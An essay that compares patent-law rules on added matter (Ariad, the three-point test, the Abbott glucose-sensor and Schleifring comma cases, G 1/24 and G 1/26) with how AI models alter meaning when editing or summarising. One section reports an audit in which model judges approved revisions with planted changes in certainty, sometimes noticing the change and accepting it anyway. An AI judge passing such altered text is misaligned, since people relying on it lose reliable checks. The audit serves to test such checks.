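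The leading case is *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010), decided by the full Federal Circuit, the court that hears American patent appeals. Ariad's patent claimed methods of reducing the activity of NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes involved in immune responses. The application named three kinds of molecules that might do this but gave no working examples. A jury sided with Ariad, but the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict. It held the claims invalid because the application described a goal and a research plan without showing that the inventors had a way to reach the goal.

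The court asked whether the application "reasonably conveys" to skilled readers that the inventor possessed the claimed invention on the filing date. Ariad's expert relied on a drawing that gave the sequence of one suitable inhibitor, but the drawing first appeared in a 1991 application and the relevant filing date was in 1989. As in Europe, a description that only makes the invention obvious is not enough.

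In practice, "reasonably conveys" is often a more forgiving standard than "directly and unambiguously". Hughes observes that the European standard causes problems for foreign applicants who are used to more lenient rules. The two systems also differ on whether an applicant can add facts that were true all along. Under the American patent office's manual for examiners, an applicant who has described a device may later add a function or property that the device necessarily has. The applicant with the undescribed property in de Lange's example might therefore succeed in the United States and fail in Europe.

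The idea of possession helps when someone asks an AI model to expand a rough draft. A shop owner might write "we should do something to keep regular customers", and the model might turn this into a loyalty card with a 10% discount. The draft shows that the owner had the goal, but not that they had this plan, just as Ariad's application didn't contain a working inhibitor. The owner may well like the loyalty card, but the model should present it as a suggestion, not as a fuller statement of what the owner had already decided.

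*Mondis v. LG* (2025) concerns what an examiner's approval can prove. The patent covered a display that stores an identification number, which in the original description identified an individual display unit. To distinguish the claim from earlier technology, the applicant amended it so that the number identified "at least a type" of display. The examiner accepted the amendment, and a jury later found that LG had failed to prove the claims invalid.

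The Federal Circuit reversed. Mondis had argued that the examiner's acceptance supported the jury's verdict, but the court held that acceptance alone was not enough evidence that the original described a number for a type of display. Otherwise, almost any amendment an examiner accepted would be safe from this objection. The Enlarged Board took a similar view in G 1/93.

Unlike an examiner, an author reviewing an AI edit can choose to adopt a new claim. But clicking "accept" doesn't show that the claim was in the draft, or even that the author noticed it. A developer who counted accepted edits as faithful would, like Mondis, be treating approval as evidence that the claim was in the original.

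## Material removed or generalised

An editor can add a claim by cutting words. Suppose a nurse writes "The patient can walk to the bathroom with a frame", and an AI model asked to shorten the notes returns "The patient can walk to the bathroom". Every remaining word is the nurse's, but a colleague on the next shift would conclude that the patient can manage without the frame. The frame was a condition of the claim, and removing a condition usually makes a claim broader.

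Deleting a feature from a patent claim likewise extends the claim to things that lack that feature, because a claim covers only products or methods that have every feature it lists. The disclosure test is whether the deletion gives the skilled reader new technical information. xepc's *CLR II E 1.9 Intermediate generalisations*, a copy of part of the EPO's case law book, summarises a board's explanation of this in T 461/05. If a feature was necessary in the original example, readers learn from the shortened claim that the invention supposedly works without it. The board saw no reason why the omitted features were necessary, so it allowed the amendment.

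### Taking one feature from a combination

A patent application usually describes the invention in general terms and then gives detailed examples, which patent lawyers call *embodiments*. Applicants who have to narrow the general claim often add features from an embodiment, but rarely all of them, because each one reduces the protection. If they add some features but leave out others that the application presented alongside them, the result is an *intermediate generalisation*, which is broader than the embodiment but narrower than the general description. The EPO's *1.9. Intermediate generalisations* notes that boards normally do not allow this.

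Suppose a patent application describes a travel mug and gives one example, with a screw lid, a silicone ring under the lid and a blue handle. The applicant adds the screw lid to the claim but not the ring or the handle. The lid clearly doesn't need a blue handle to work. But the ring may be what stops the mug leaking, in which case the application never disclosed a screw lid that works without one.

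The boards allow the omission only if the skilled reader would see no clear functional or structural relationship between the features the applicant took and those left out. They also ask whether the features are "inextricably linked". In T 500/11, an applicant took a chromium level of 550 parts per million from one example of a chemical process, without the example's other settings. The board accepted this because adding chromium was enough to produce the improvement the invention aimed at. In T 25/03, the board refused to let an applicant take isolated steps from a sequence that the application presented as essential to the result.

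Features can be described together without depending on each other. Just Patent Law's *T 0824/23* (2026) reports that a board allowed a patent claim that specified how two surfaces of a toilet bowl meet but left out the flushing system described with them. The board asked whether a skilled reader would have thought the omitted features necessary for the effect of the added one, and held that their shared "context" was not decisive.

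### The three-point test and its critics

For many years the boards used a checklist for deletions. In T 331/87, a board of the EPO (1989) held that removing or replacing a feature may be acceptable if the skilled reader would directly and unambiguously recognise three things:

- The application did not explain the feature as essential.
- The feature is not indispensable to the invention's function, given the technical problem the invention solves.
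- Removing or replacing it requires no real modification of other features to compensate.

The case concerned a machine that combined a punch press with a laser cutter. In the original claim, the main frame carried the laser's cutting head. The amended claim required only that the head stay in a fixed horizontal position relative to the frame. The inventors wanted the punch and the laser to share one control system and one mechanism for moving the workpiece, without the press shaking the laser's beam generator. They therefore had to keep the generator apart from the press and the cutting head in line with the punch. Mounting the head on the frame was one good way to do this, but others would work, so the board allowed the change.

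The board contrasted an earlier case, T 260/85, about an electrical connector with an air space inside it. That application had repeatedly emphasised the reasons for the air space, so the applicant could not delete it. K's Law (2010) describes a towel dispenser case that illustrates the point about compensating changes. The applicant deleted the solar panel that powered the dispenser's control circuitry, so the circuitry needs power from somewhere else.

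The evidence that a feature is inessential also has to come from the application. According to xepc's *CLR II E 1.4.3 Omission of a feature presented as essential*, the patent owner in T 784/97 argued that an earlier publication would have shown readers that they could do without the feature. The board held that the answer depended on what the original documents taught. Likewise, an AI model should not delete "in adults" from a report of a trial in adults, even if other studies show that the drug works in children.

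xepc's *CLR II E 1.4.4.C Decisions criticising the three-point test* summarises why several boards later objected to the test. In T 910/03, the board disliked asking whether a feature was indispensable, because examiners must then separate features that contribute to the invention's function from those that do not. The Enlarged Board had rejected a similar approach in a ruling on priority dates, partly because such judgments might be arbitrary. In T 2311/10, a board called the test unhelpful or even misleading for intermediate generalisations. It added that the technical problem must be one a reader can find in the application, and that people applying the test had not always respected this.

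The sharpest criticism of the three-point test came in T 1852/13 in 2017. Frederiksen, in *EPO*, quotes the board's conclusion that the test "is no longer to be applied". The board pointed out that T 331/87 says only that a deletion which meets the three conditions "may not" violate the rule, in the sense of "might not", so an amendment could meet all three and still add matter. The board preferred to use the disclosure test for every kind of amendment. Reddie & Grose's *Removing unwanted features from a patent claim* explains that the board nevertheless applied the three-point test to the facts as well and got the same result.

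The EPO's *1.4.4 The essentiality or three-point test* notes that boards frequently applied the test until 2012 and now seldom do. The office's examiners still use a modified version, reproduced in xepc's *GL H V 3.1 Replacement or removal of features from a claim*, as an aid. A deletion that fails any of its conditions breaks the rule, and one that meets them all must still pass the disclosure test. According to the EPO, the board in T 437/17 also called the conditions necessary but not sufficient, though it agreed with an earlier board that the test should not be applied at all.

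### A glucose sensor without its seal

Abbott makes the FreeStyle Libre, a glucose monitor that people with diabetes wear on their skin. Abbott's patent covers a device with two parts. One part holds a thin sensor whose tip goes under the skin, and it fits into a recess in the underside of the other, an enclosure containing the electronics. The two examples of this arrangement in the application that Abbott mainly relied on had an elastomeric (rubber-like) seal in the recess. Abbott's main claim included the recess but not the seal. Sibio, which had launched a competing monitor in Europe at the end of 2023, argued that omitting the seal was an unallowable intermediate generalisation.

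On 13 August 2026, the Court of Appeal of the Unified Patent Court (2026) rejected that argument and upheld the patent. The judges first identified the core of the invention. Because the sensor enters from below, the two parts can come together inside an applicator before any adhesive touches the skin. The user can then move the applicator to find the right spot and attach the whole device in one step.

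The judges next found that the seal protected the electrical connection but did not create it, since the connection forms when the contacts on the two parts meet. They therefore saw no functional relationship between the seal and the features that let the user position the device freely. This is probably the most debatable step in their reasoning. One example in the application describes a seal that includes conductive material lined up with the sensor's contacts. This suggests that the same part both sealed the connection and carried the current, but the judges treated these as separate functions.

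The judges looked at the rest of the application to find out whether the recess and the seal were structurally linked. It described other ways to seal the connection, including a gasket and snap fittings that lock the parts together. The gasket appeared in an example where the sensor enters from above, but the judges saw no reason why the direction would affect sealing. They also rejected Sibio's view that only examples covered by the claim were relevant, because the disclosure test requires reading the whole application.

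The remaining question was whether leaving the seal out of the claim implied that the device works without one. The judges decided it did not, because an engineer in this field knows that moisture and dirt can short-circuit unprotected contacts. Such a reader "would not think no sealing is required" and would choose a suitable method, so the omission conveyed no new technical information. In an earlier order in the same dispute, the Unified Patent Court (2025) reasoned similarly about the sharp that carries the sensor through the skin. The claim doesn't mention a sharp, but no skilled reader would think the sensor could get under the skin without one.

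### Other judges, the same application

Other judges had applied the same disclosure test to the same application and reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2024, the Hague division of the Unified Patent Court (2024) refused Abbott a preliminary injunction against Sibio because it thought the patent was probably invalid. Both of Abbott's main examples put a seal in the recess, and the judges thought the seal was important for keeping out moisture because the user assembles the device. Abbott pointed to another example whose description mentions no seal, but the judges replied that failing to mention a feature in one passage does not mean the device can do without it.

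The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2025 and granted the injunction. In July, the Paris division of the Unified Patent Court (2025) refused to revoke the patent, and Sibio's appeal led to the 2026 ruling. The same five judges heard both appeals, so their second ruling supports the first less than agreement from a new panel would have.

The judges disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. The Hague judges expected Abbott to show that the seal and the recess were not linked, whereas the Paris judges expected Sibio to show that they were, with a concrete explanation based on the original application, and held that it had not done so. When a document gives little evidence either way, the burden of proof can decide the case. An often-cited EPO decision, T 962/98, is closer to the Hague approach because it requires the skilled reader to recognise "without any doubt"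 that the extracted features are not closely related to the rest.

The result also depends on how one describes the invention's purpose. Sibio argued that the invention's intended technical effect was irrelevant to added matter. The Unified Patent Court's appeal judges held that it was relevant because it helps show whether a reader would see a link between the omitted feature and the others. The application gives its aims as ease of use, reliability, and less inconvenience and pain, and a seal that prevents short circuits clearly helps with reliability. But the appeal judges treated reliability as a general requirement and concentrated on positioning the device freely and attaching it in one step.

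The Paris judges had been more cautious. They accepted that it can be "difficult or even artificial" to separate features that serve an invention's object from those the device needs to function at all. This is close to the criticism in T 910/03. Judges have to ask about purpose, because a part can only be necessary for something, but defining that purpose narrowly makes more features look dispensable.

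### A drug without its surface area

In T 1535/23, a board of the EPO (2025) refused to let Pfizer omit a feature from a patent on the cancer drug palbociclib. The original claim covered a method of making crystals of the drug with a specific surface area of at most 2 square metres per gram. Pfizer dropped that limit and identified the crystals by their X-ray pattern and particle size instead.

Pfizer argued that the invention was about larger particles, and cited passages that described particle size without mentioning surface area. One of them began "In another aspect", which could easily introduce a separate version of the invention. The EPO's opposition division had accepted the amended claim. The board disagreed, because every independent claim in the original application included the surface area limit. It read Pfizer's passages as further details of crystals that already met that limit,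 and revoked the patent.

The board said its decision was consistent with the February 2025 order in Abbott's favour because only the facts differed. This is mostly convincing, since Abbott's application offered several ways to seal the contacts, while Pfizer's treated the surface area as part of the invention throughout. The board's use of one laboratory example is less convincing. The board called the X-ray pattern, particle size and surface area "inextricably linked" because the example reported all three, but in the toilet case a board held that appearing in the same context was not enough to link features in this way.

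The board also objected that Pfizer's new claim covered crystals with a larger surface area than the application supported. Abbott's claim, read literally, covers devices with no seal, so the reader's background knowledge explains the different results better than coverage alone. An engineer will seal electrical contacts without being told to, but a chemist who reads Pfizer's amended claim has no obvious reason to keep the surface area below 2.

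### Summaries and tightening edits

When an AI model shortens a text, what remains may depend on the words it cut. The shortened text depends on a missing qualifier if, without it, a claim might be false or advice might fail.

| Original | Shortened version | Effect of the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The ointment cleared the rash in adults who used it twice a day." | "The ointment cleared the rash." | Extends the result to children and to other doses |
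| "We met in the small room on Tuesday and agreed to delay the launch." | "We agreed to delay the launch." | Leaves the decision unchanged |
| "Switch off the power, then replace the light fitting." | "Replace the light fitting." | Removes a safety step that an electrician would supply but a beginner might not |

Qualifiers such as "usually", "in most patients" and the student's "perhaps" are easy cases, because they modify the very statement that survives.

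Summaries can also overgeneralise by leaving out part of a combination. Suppose a school reports that attendance rose after it moved the start of the day to 9.30 and began serving free breakfasts, and a model summarises this as "Starting later raised attendance". The report gives no evidence that the later start would have worked alone. "Attendance rose after the school started later and offered breakfast" is nearly as short and includes both changes.

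The reasoning about the missing seal is harder to apply to AI revisions because the judges assumed a reader who had the whole application and the relevant expertise. People often read a summary because they lack the time or knowledge to read the original, so they are less likely to supply a missing condition themselves. The light-fitting instruction may be safe in a note between electricians but dangerous in a guide for new homeowners.

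An AI model has one advantage over a patent court, because the principal can tell it what the summary is for. A manager who asks only for the costs in a bridge report doesn't need the welding specifications. But if the cost estimate assumes that steel prices stay flat, the summary has to include that assumption, because the figure depends on it. The model should take the purpose from the instruction or the original, and not choose one that justifies a cut it has already made.

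The three-point test is still useful here as a warning, especially its question about compensating changes. If a model deletes a paragraph and then has to rewrite the next one so that it makes sense, the deleted paragraph was probably supporting it. If no rewriting is needed, that proves little, since many sentences still read smoothly after a model removes an important exception. The examiners' guidelines also require that when an applicant deletes several features at once, what remains must work without them. A summary usually makes many cuts, so someone checking it should also ask whether the shortened argument or set of instructions works by itself.

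If a model is unsure whether a qualifier matters, it should usually keep it, since "in adults" adds only two words. A one-paragraph summary of a long report can't keep every condition, but the model can tell the principal which ones it left out.

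## The reader who decides whether meaning changed

Every test of whether a revision is faithful has to assume a particular kind of reader. Abbott, for example, kept its patent because the judges assumed a reader who would seal electrical contacts without being told to. Competent readers can disagree even about a single sentence, and in two cases at the European Patent Office (EPO), the owner lost a patent because of a comma.

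### A missing comma

Schleifring, a German company, owned a patent on a joint that transfers power and data between the rotating and stationary parts of a CT scanner. The patent's main claim described the joint's plastic body with the words "said body having a free inner bore holding a capacitive data link". The bore is the opening that accommodates the patient, and the link carries the data. Siemens Healthcare, which opposed the patent, took the phrase to mean that the bore holds the link. Schleifring took it to mean that the body has a bore and also holds the link. The application as filed disclosed only the second arrangement, so the claim contained added matter if Siemens's reading was right.

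In T 1473/19, the EPO's *Datasheet for the decision of 30 September 2022* (2022), the board agreed with Siemens and revoked the patent. It reasoned that without a comma or an "and", a reader attaches "holding" to the nearest noun before it, which is the bore. Schleifring objected that a bore is empty space and can't hold anything. The board answered that a bore includes the surface around the hole, which can hold a component.

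Schleifring also pointed to the description, where only the body holds a link. The board considered the description but found no definition there and nothing that ruled out a further link in the bore. It added that readers have no duty to prefer an interpretation that keeps the claim within the original. This seems right, because the reader is trying to find out whether the claim stays within the original and can't start by assuming it does. Someone checking an AI edit makes the same mistake if they reason that the new sentence must mean what the old one did because the model can't have meant to change the claim.

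The board's reasoning makes the grammar seem more obvious than it was to the people involved. The EPO's opposition division first agreed with Siemens, then changed its mind at the hearing. Siemens responded with an opinion from a language expert, while Schleifring pointed out that the first examiner was a native English speaker and technically qualified. The board held that interpretation is ultimately a legal question that it had to answer itself.

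Abel & Imray (2023), a firm of patent attorneys, report that the patent office had proposed the wording, and the decision confirms this. The examining division inserted "having a free inner bore" into the text it sent Schleifring for approval. Without those five words, the phrase reads "said body holding a capacitive data link", which matches what Schleifring had disclosed. The insertion gave the unchanged word "holding" a new subject. Schleifring approved the text by filing translations and paying a fee, and the board treated it as responsible for any error that remained. Adding the missing commas after grant would have extended the patent's protection, so the board didn't allow that either.

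AI models make the same kind of edit whenever they insert a detail into the middle of a sentence. The checker has to reread the whole sentence. The original did disclose a bore, so someone who checked only the inserted words, "having a free inner bore", would find nothing wrong.

The other case concerned a Boeing patent on choosing between networks for aircraft communications. Richter (2021) reports that the words of three features stayed the same, but a comma now separated the first from the second and left the second and third in one clause. This allowed a reading that differed from the claim as originally filed. Boeing argued that readers should use the description and drawings to settle an ambiguity. The board rejected this argument in T 1127/16, holding that a claim should essentially be read on its own. It dismissed Boeing's appeal against the loss of its patent.

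Boeing's board refused to use the description to resolve the ambiguity, while Schleifring's board considered the description and found that it didn't change the answer. Siemens drew a stricter rule from the Boeing case, that an amendment fails if even one of its possible meanings was missing from the original. That rule would make sense for a dosage instruction, because one misreading could hurt someone. But it would rule out many harmless edits to ordinary prose, since most sentences have some reading that nobody intended.

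### How far context can rescue a sentence

Some EPO boards used to consult the description only when a claim seemed unclear on its own. The Enlarged Board of Appeal ended this practice in G 1/24, the EPO's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 18 June 2025* (2025). The case concerned a tobacco product containing a "gathered sheet". The patent's owner, Philip Morris, wanted the term to have its usual meaning. Its opponent wanted a broader meaning drawn from the description, which would have made the claim cover something already known. The Enlarged Board ruled that readers must always consult the description and drawings when assessing whether an invention is patentable. One of its reasons was that anyone who finds a claim clear has already interpreted it.

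The same reasoning applies to an automated check that sends only unclear sentences for a full reading. The check might not send "Costs rose by 5%", which looks clear on its own, even if the previous page defines "costs" as excluding wages.

The ruling didn't settle what readers should do with the information they find. IPKat's *First use of G 1/24 to broaden clear claim language (T 1849/23)* (2025), a post on an intellectual property law blog, quotes several boards that refused to narrow a claim because of examples in the description. One of them distinguished establishing a term's "proper technical meaning" from adding limits that the claim doesn't contain. The board in the tobacco case took a different view when the case returned to it, holding that "consulting" the description and "using" it are the same thing, according to IPKat's *Description amendments can extend protection (T 439/22)*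 (2026).

A patent dispute over steel shows why this is important when judging added matter. ArcelorMittal had applied for a patent on coated steel strips containing titanium and nitrogen in a weight ratio above 3.42. The granted claim required only that "the ratio of titanium to nitrogen is in excess of 3.42". POSCO, a competitor, objected that this could also mean a molar ratio, which compares numbers of atoms rather than weights, and that the application had never disclosed one.

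The two readings describe different steels. A titanium atom weighs about 3.42 times as much as a nitrogen atom, so a weight ratio of 3.42 means one titanium atom for each nitrogen atom. That is just enough titanium to bind all the nitrogen and keep it from combining with the boron in the steel. A molar ratio of 3.42 would require more than three times as much titanium, or a weight ratio of about 11.7.

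In T 873/24, the EPO's *Datasheet for the interlocutory decision of 3 February 2026* (2026), the board found that earlier boards had followed three approaches, which led to different results here:

| What readers may take from the description | What the ratio can mean | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the technical field, and so who the skilled reader is | Weight or molar | Added matter |
| Enough context to exclude incompatible meanings, but no new limits or extensions | Weight or molar, since extra titanium would also bind the nitrogen | Added matter |
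| Whatever the patent as a whole shows about the term, whether broader or narrower | Weight only | No added matter |

The third approach gives the most convincing reading of this claim. Titanium and nitrogen balance at a ratio of 3.42 only if the ratio is by weight, and the patent mentions no other kind. ArcelorMittal also made a good argument from consistency. A later passage in its application gave the ratio without a unit, and the board took the unit from an earlier passage on the same page. ArcelorMittal asked why the claim shouldn't get its unit in the same way. The board answered that the claims themselves contain no similar context, but this leaves open whether the description counts.

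The board referred that question to the Enlarged Board, where it became G 1/26 in June 2026. The EPO's *Referral to the Enlarged Board of Appeal* lists one procedural question, about when boards may make such referrals, and four substantive ones. In plainer words, the four are:

- Does the priority of the claims generally prevent readers from adding to a claim a feature that appears only in the description or drawings?
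- If not, do readers interpret the claims, description and drawings in one process, excluding only meanings that clearly contradict the general technical understanding of the claim's terms?
- When checking for added matter, must they test every meaning that makes technical sense from the claim alone?
- If not, is it enough that the original application discloses the meaning that emerges from the patent as a whole?

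The Enlarged Board has not yet answered. The EPO (2026) gave outside parties until 30 November 2026 to comment. Examiners will keep following the existing guidelines in the meantime, according to the EPO's *New referral G 1/26*. The law firm D Young & Co notes in *G1/26 referral* that the Enlarged Board could still decline the referral or reword the questions.

The Enlarged Board has, however, given strong hints in G 1/25, decided on 3 September 2026, which was about whether patent owners must rewrite the description after they amend the claims. It held that they must only if the amendment creates an inconsistency that makes the patent breach a legal requirement. Examples that fall outside the new claims don't by themselves create such an inconsistency. It has to leave the reader in "real doubt" about what the claim means.

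As Wolters Kluwer's *G 1/25* explains, the Enlarged Board also used the decision to clarify G 1/24. Readers should determine a claim's meaning from all the parts together, rather than opening the description only if the claim leaves them uncertain. A sensible definition in the description may make a term broader or narrower, but the description can't impose a limit or extension "for which the claim wording provides no basis". The same principles apply to added matter. Wolters Kluwer therefore expects the answers to the four questions to be no, largely yes, no and yes, which would favour ArcelorMittal.

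It is less clear whether Schleifring would win today. *New referral on claim interpretation and relevance of G1/24 to added matter* points out that the amended claims in the comma cases were inconsistent with everything else the documents disclosed. Schleifring's wording also gives some support to both readings, so choosing the body would not give the claim a meaning its wording doesn't support. But the board in Schleifring had already considered the description and found that nothing there excluded a second link, and a board could still give that answer today.

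The approach in G 1/25 is a sensible default for AI editing if the reader gets the whole document. If page one says that all prices exclude tax, an editor doesn't need to repeat "before tax" in every sentence. But when someone copies one of those sentences into an email, the recipient doesn't see the explanation on page one.

Since context helps determine meaning, an editor can also change what a claim means by editing only the text around it. The steel decision describes an older case, T 1239/03, in which a claim used "%" without specifying weight or moles. Two examples in the description made moles the more likely reading. The patent owner wanted to delete them, but the board refused because readers would then have tended to assume weight, which the original didn't support.

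### Errors that anyone can see

Schleifring also asked the board to correct the phrase as an error. It argued that both the error and the correction were obvious, as G 3/89 and G 11/91 require. The board refused because Rule 139, on corrections, covers mistakes in documents filed with the office, and here the office had written the words itself. The board added that the rule doesn't apply to a patent after grant.

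Schleifring would probably have failed on the substance too. The board had found that a bore holding a data link made technical sense, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

The two conditions work well for proofreading by AI, where the temptation is to fix whatever looks unlikely:

| Text | Is an error evident? | Is only one correction possible? | What the model should do |
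| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We recieved the parcel." | Yes | Yes | Correct it |
| "The test result were negative." | Yes | No: "result was" or "results were" | Ask whether there was one result or several |
| "We meet on Tuesday 9 December 2026." | Yes, since that day is a Wednesday | No: the day or the date could be wrong | Ask |
| "The nurse spoke to the patient holding the chart." | No | Does not arise | Leave it |
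| "The committee will now approve the plan", where the author meant "not" | No | Does not arise | Leave it |

The second example is a plain grammatical mistake that most people would expect a proofreader to fix without comment, but the two possible corrections differ on whether there was one result or several. The rest of the document can show which correction is right in such cases. If the invitation also puts the meeting on the day after Monday's deadline, the date must be 8 December.

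The fourth example has the same structure as Schleifring's claim. A comma after "patient" would mean that the nurse has the chart. A model might add one because nurses usually carry the charts, but that is a guess about the facts, and the sentence makes sense without the comma.

Language models are good at finding the most likely correction, but other corrections may also be possible. If a model is 90% sure the author meant Wednesday, and its confidence is accurate, making the change would send people to the meeting on the wrong day one time in ten. The last example shows a drawback of the rule, because following it leaves a serious mistake in place. A proofreader who suspects that "now" should be "not" ought to say so. The patent rule is therefore most useful as a limit on corrections that a model makes silently, while a reasonable suspicion is enough for a visible suggestion.

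### Models as judges of meaning

Authors don't always have time to check every edit, and researchers who study thousands of rewrites can't read them all, so both may ask another model whether a revision preserved the meaning. In November 2026, Kaliutau, who distinguished preserving a passage's message from preserving its commitments, tested models in this role by planting changes so that the right answer was known.

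The audit used 80 short passages on different topics, taken from a public dataset of text written by language models. In each passage, one statement was changed to express a different degree of certainty, frequency or precision. For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 would fit the original but contradict the revision, so even someone who doesn't know the actual water content can tell that the claim changed.

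Kaliutau then prepared three tests from each passage:

1. The judge saw the original next to a copy in which only the planted change differed.
2. The judge saw the original next to a version in which the model Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which it had to keep word for word.
3. The judge saw the same reworded version, but its instructions now included a short checklist. This told it to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causes, and to reject any change in certainty even if the gist matched.

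Four models acted as judges. Since every altered version contained a changed commitment, each approval counted as a mistake:

| Judge | Planted change alone | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
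| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with usable verdicts in both tests, Kaliutau found that rewording raised mistaken approvals by 23.3 (GLM) to 60.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points, and it never corrected a mistaken approval. The checklist lowered mistaken approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

The judges weren't careless in general. Each time, they also saw a version that directly contradicted the original and one that only added a heading. They rejected every contradiction and accepted 909 of the 924 headings. But a shift from "often" to "always" falls between a contradiction and a cosmetic change, as do many of the unwanted changes that models make.

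Rewording a passage may hide a change in its meaning. When only one word differs, even a crude comparison finds it. In the typical reworded passage, only about a fifth of the text outside the altered sentence still matched the original word for word, so the planted change was one of dozens of differences.

But some judges apparently noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected this edit when nothing else had changed. When the passage was also reworded, it approved the result, describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage and cited the change in frequency.

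Here the model noticed the change but applied a faulty standard. The judges were originally asked whether a version "preserves the meaning" without being told how much difference was acceptable. The checklist supplied both a stricter definition and a list of things to look for, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Kaliutau also searched the judges' explanations for the old and new qualifiers. Both appeared in the explanations for 13 of Qwen's 27 mistaken approvals but in none of Gemma's 61. Gemma may have missed the changes more often, though the explanations had to be under 35 words and might have left out something it had noticed.

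### What the audit leaves open

The most important gap is that nobody knows how often the checklist would make the judges reject a faithful paraphrase, because the only harmless revision they saw was the added heading. A judge that rejects everything would also have a perfect record on planted changes. GLM's results are a small warning sign, since it accepted 74 of 78 headings without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it.

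The rewording also introduced other possible changes of meaning in most of the reworded passages Kaliutau reviewed, so a judge with the checklist could reject a passage without noticing the planted change. That verdict would still be correct, but the drop in mistaken approvals doesn't show how often the judges caught the change to the qualifier. The extra changes also make the results without the checklist look worse, because the judges approved passages that often had more than one thing wrong.

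The study was also missing 36 of its 960 planned verdicts, and only three of its eight planned comparisons met the standards for completeness and controls that Kaliutau had set beforehand. These gaps matter little for the main result, because every effect kept its direction even when Kaliutau filled in the missing verdicts in the least favourable way.

The figures are harder to apply to everyday editing. One model did all the rewording, the passages came from AI rather than people, and Kaliutau selected edits that clearly changed the meaning. The four judges are either fairly small models with downloadable weights or cheap "flash" versions, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. The audit shows that a judge can fail in this way, but not how often a commercial editing tool would. Still, researchers who only ask a model whether the meaning survived, as some do, could easily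 report too few changes.

Kaliutau counted every approval as a mistake because the altered sentence stayed the same, but as the comma cases suggest, keeping a sentence's words doesn't always keep its meaning. In one reworded passage, the sentence after the planted "always" gave an explicit exception. A reader who takes the passage as a whole, as the Enlarged Board recommends, might take "always" to mean "usually", which would make approval defensible. Such cases were probably rare, since the planted change remained clear in 22 of the 24 passages reviewed.

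A model that checks edits therefore needs to compare both individual sentences and the text around them. Kaliutau recommends showing the original wording next to the edited sentence, which would expose a change from "roughly" to "exactly". The model should also read the surrounding text in both versions, or it will miss the deletion of an example that explained what "%" meant. Developers can test the model before relying on it by planting both kinds of change, along with some faithful paraphrases it should accept.

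## Other legal standards: intent, fair notice and basic structure

The disclosure test is only one legal standard for revisions. Courts judge other kinds of revision by different standards, some much more permissive, because the rules protect different people.

| Kind of revision | What the court wants to know | Whom the rule mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reissue of a granted US patent | Does the original patent clearly disclose what the owner now claims? | Competitors and others who read the patent as granted |
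| Rectification of a contract | Did the document fail to record what both parties intended? | The parties themselves |
| Final version of a US regulation | Could people have foreseen it from the proposal? | People with a right to comment |
| Change to a lawsuit after the deadline | Does the new claim arise from the events in the original? | The opponent |
| Change to California's constitution by popular initiative | Is the change so large or so basic that it needs a slower procedure? | Everyone living under the constitution |

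### What the inventor meant to claim

The owner of a US patent who discovers a mistake after grant can surrender the patent and ask for a corrected one, called a *reissue*. The owner has two years from grant to ask for broader claims. The new patent must be "for the invention disclosed in the original patent".

Courts used to describe this requirement in terms of intention. In *Freeman v. Asmus* (1892), the Supreme Court rejected a reissue claim to a blast furnace because nothing in the original specification indicated that the inventor had intended to claim it. The Court had already limited the evidence of an inventor's intention in *Collar Company v. Van Dusen* (1874), where it refused to let oral testimony extend an invention beyond what the original description, drawings or Patent Office model had described, suggested or substantially indicated.

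The leading case is *U.S. Industrial Chemicals, Inc. v. Carbide & Carbon Chemicals Corp* (1942). Theodore Lefort had patented a way of making ethylene oxide by heating ethylene with oxygen and water in the presence of a catalyst. Every claim included water or steam. Carbide found in experiments that the process worked without added water, and bought the patent in 1936. Its attorney decided that Lefort should have claimed more, and drafted a sworn statement for him saying that the patent had failed to emphasise that the reaction takes place "whether or not water is present". The patent office rejected this. A second statement explained that the reaction produces some water, so adding more was optional, and the office then granted a reissue with two claims that left out the step of adding water.

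Two lower courts upheld the reissue after chemists testified that the added water made no difference, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Experts could explain technical terms but could not prove that Lefort had invented something other than what he described. The Court asked why, if he had known that the water was unnecessary, he hadn't said so. It had to appear "from the face of the instrument" that the original was meant to cover the new claims. Otherwise, an owner could drop any step from any patent by proving that the result would be the same.

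The facts show why judges distrust later evidence of a state of mind. Lefort's statements came four years after his application, in words drafted by an attorney for a company that stood to gain from them. Even an honest inventor might struggle to separate what he knew in 1932 from what he had learned since. Competitors could read the patent but had no way to know what Lefort was thinking. In *Parker & Whipple v. Yale Clock*, the U.S. Supreme Court had earlier stressed that others were already using the improvements the owner wanted to add through a reissue. The Court treated those improvements as abandoned because nothing showed that the owner had tried to secure them in the original patent.

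### From intent to the document

The patent office's appeal board later turned the Supreme Court's language into a separate requirement that the owner had an "intent to claim" the new material. The Federal Circuit rejected this in *In re Godfrey Newbold Hounsfield* (1983). Hounsfield, who had patented the CT scanner, wanted to reissue a later patent after finding a publication that might invalidate it. The board refused some of the new claims because the record showed he hadn't originally intended to claim their subject matter. The court held that a lack of intent is only one factor that "sheds light" on two real requirements, that the reissue covers the same invention and that it corrects an inadvertent error. It relied partly on *In re Mead* (1978), in which another court had said that intent to claim "has little to do with 'intent' per se" and resembles the requirement to describe the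 invention.

The board tried again with a supposedly objective test of intent to claim. The patent in *In Re James R. Amos, Chester K. Greathouse and David S. Riddle* (1991) covered rollers that hold a workpiece on a moving table and lift before they can fall off the end. The patent described lifting them with either mechanical cams or a computer, but the inventors' attorney overlooked the computer version when drafting the claims. The board found no "objective intent" to claim that version because it was missing from the original claims, the stated objects of the invention and the drawings. The Federal Circuit reversed, calling "objective intent to claim" a "legal oxymoron". The essential question was whether a skilled reader would identify the computer version as something the inventors had invented and disclosed.

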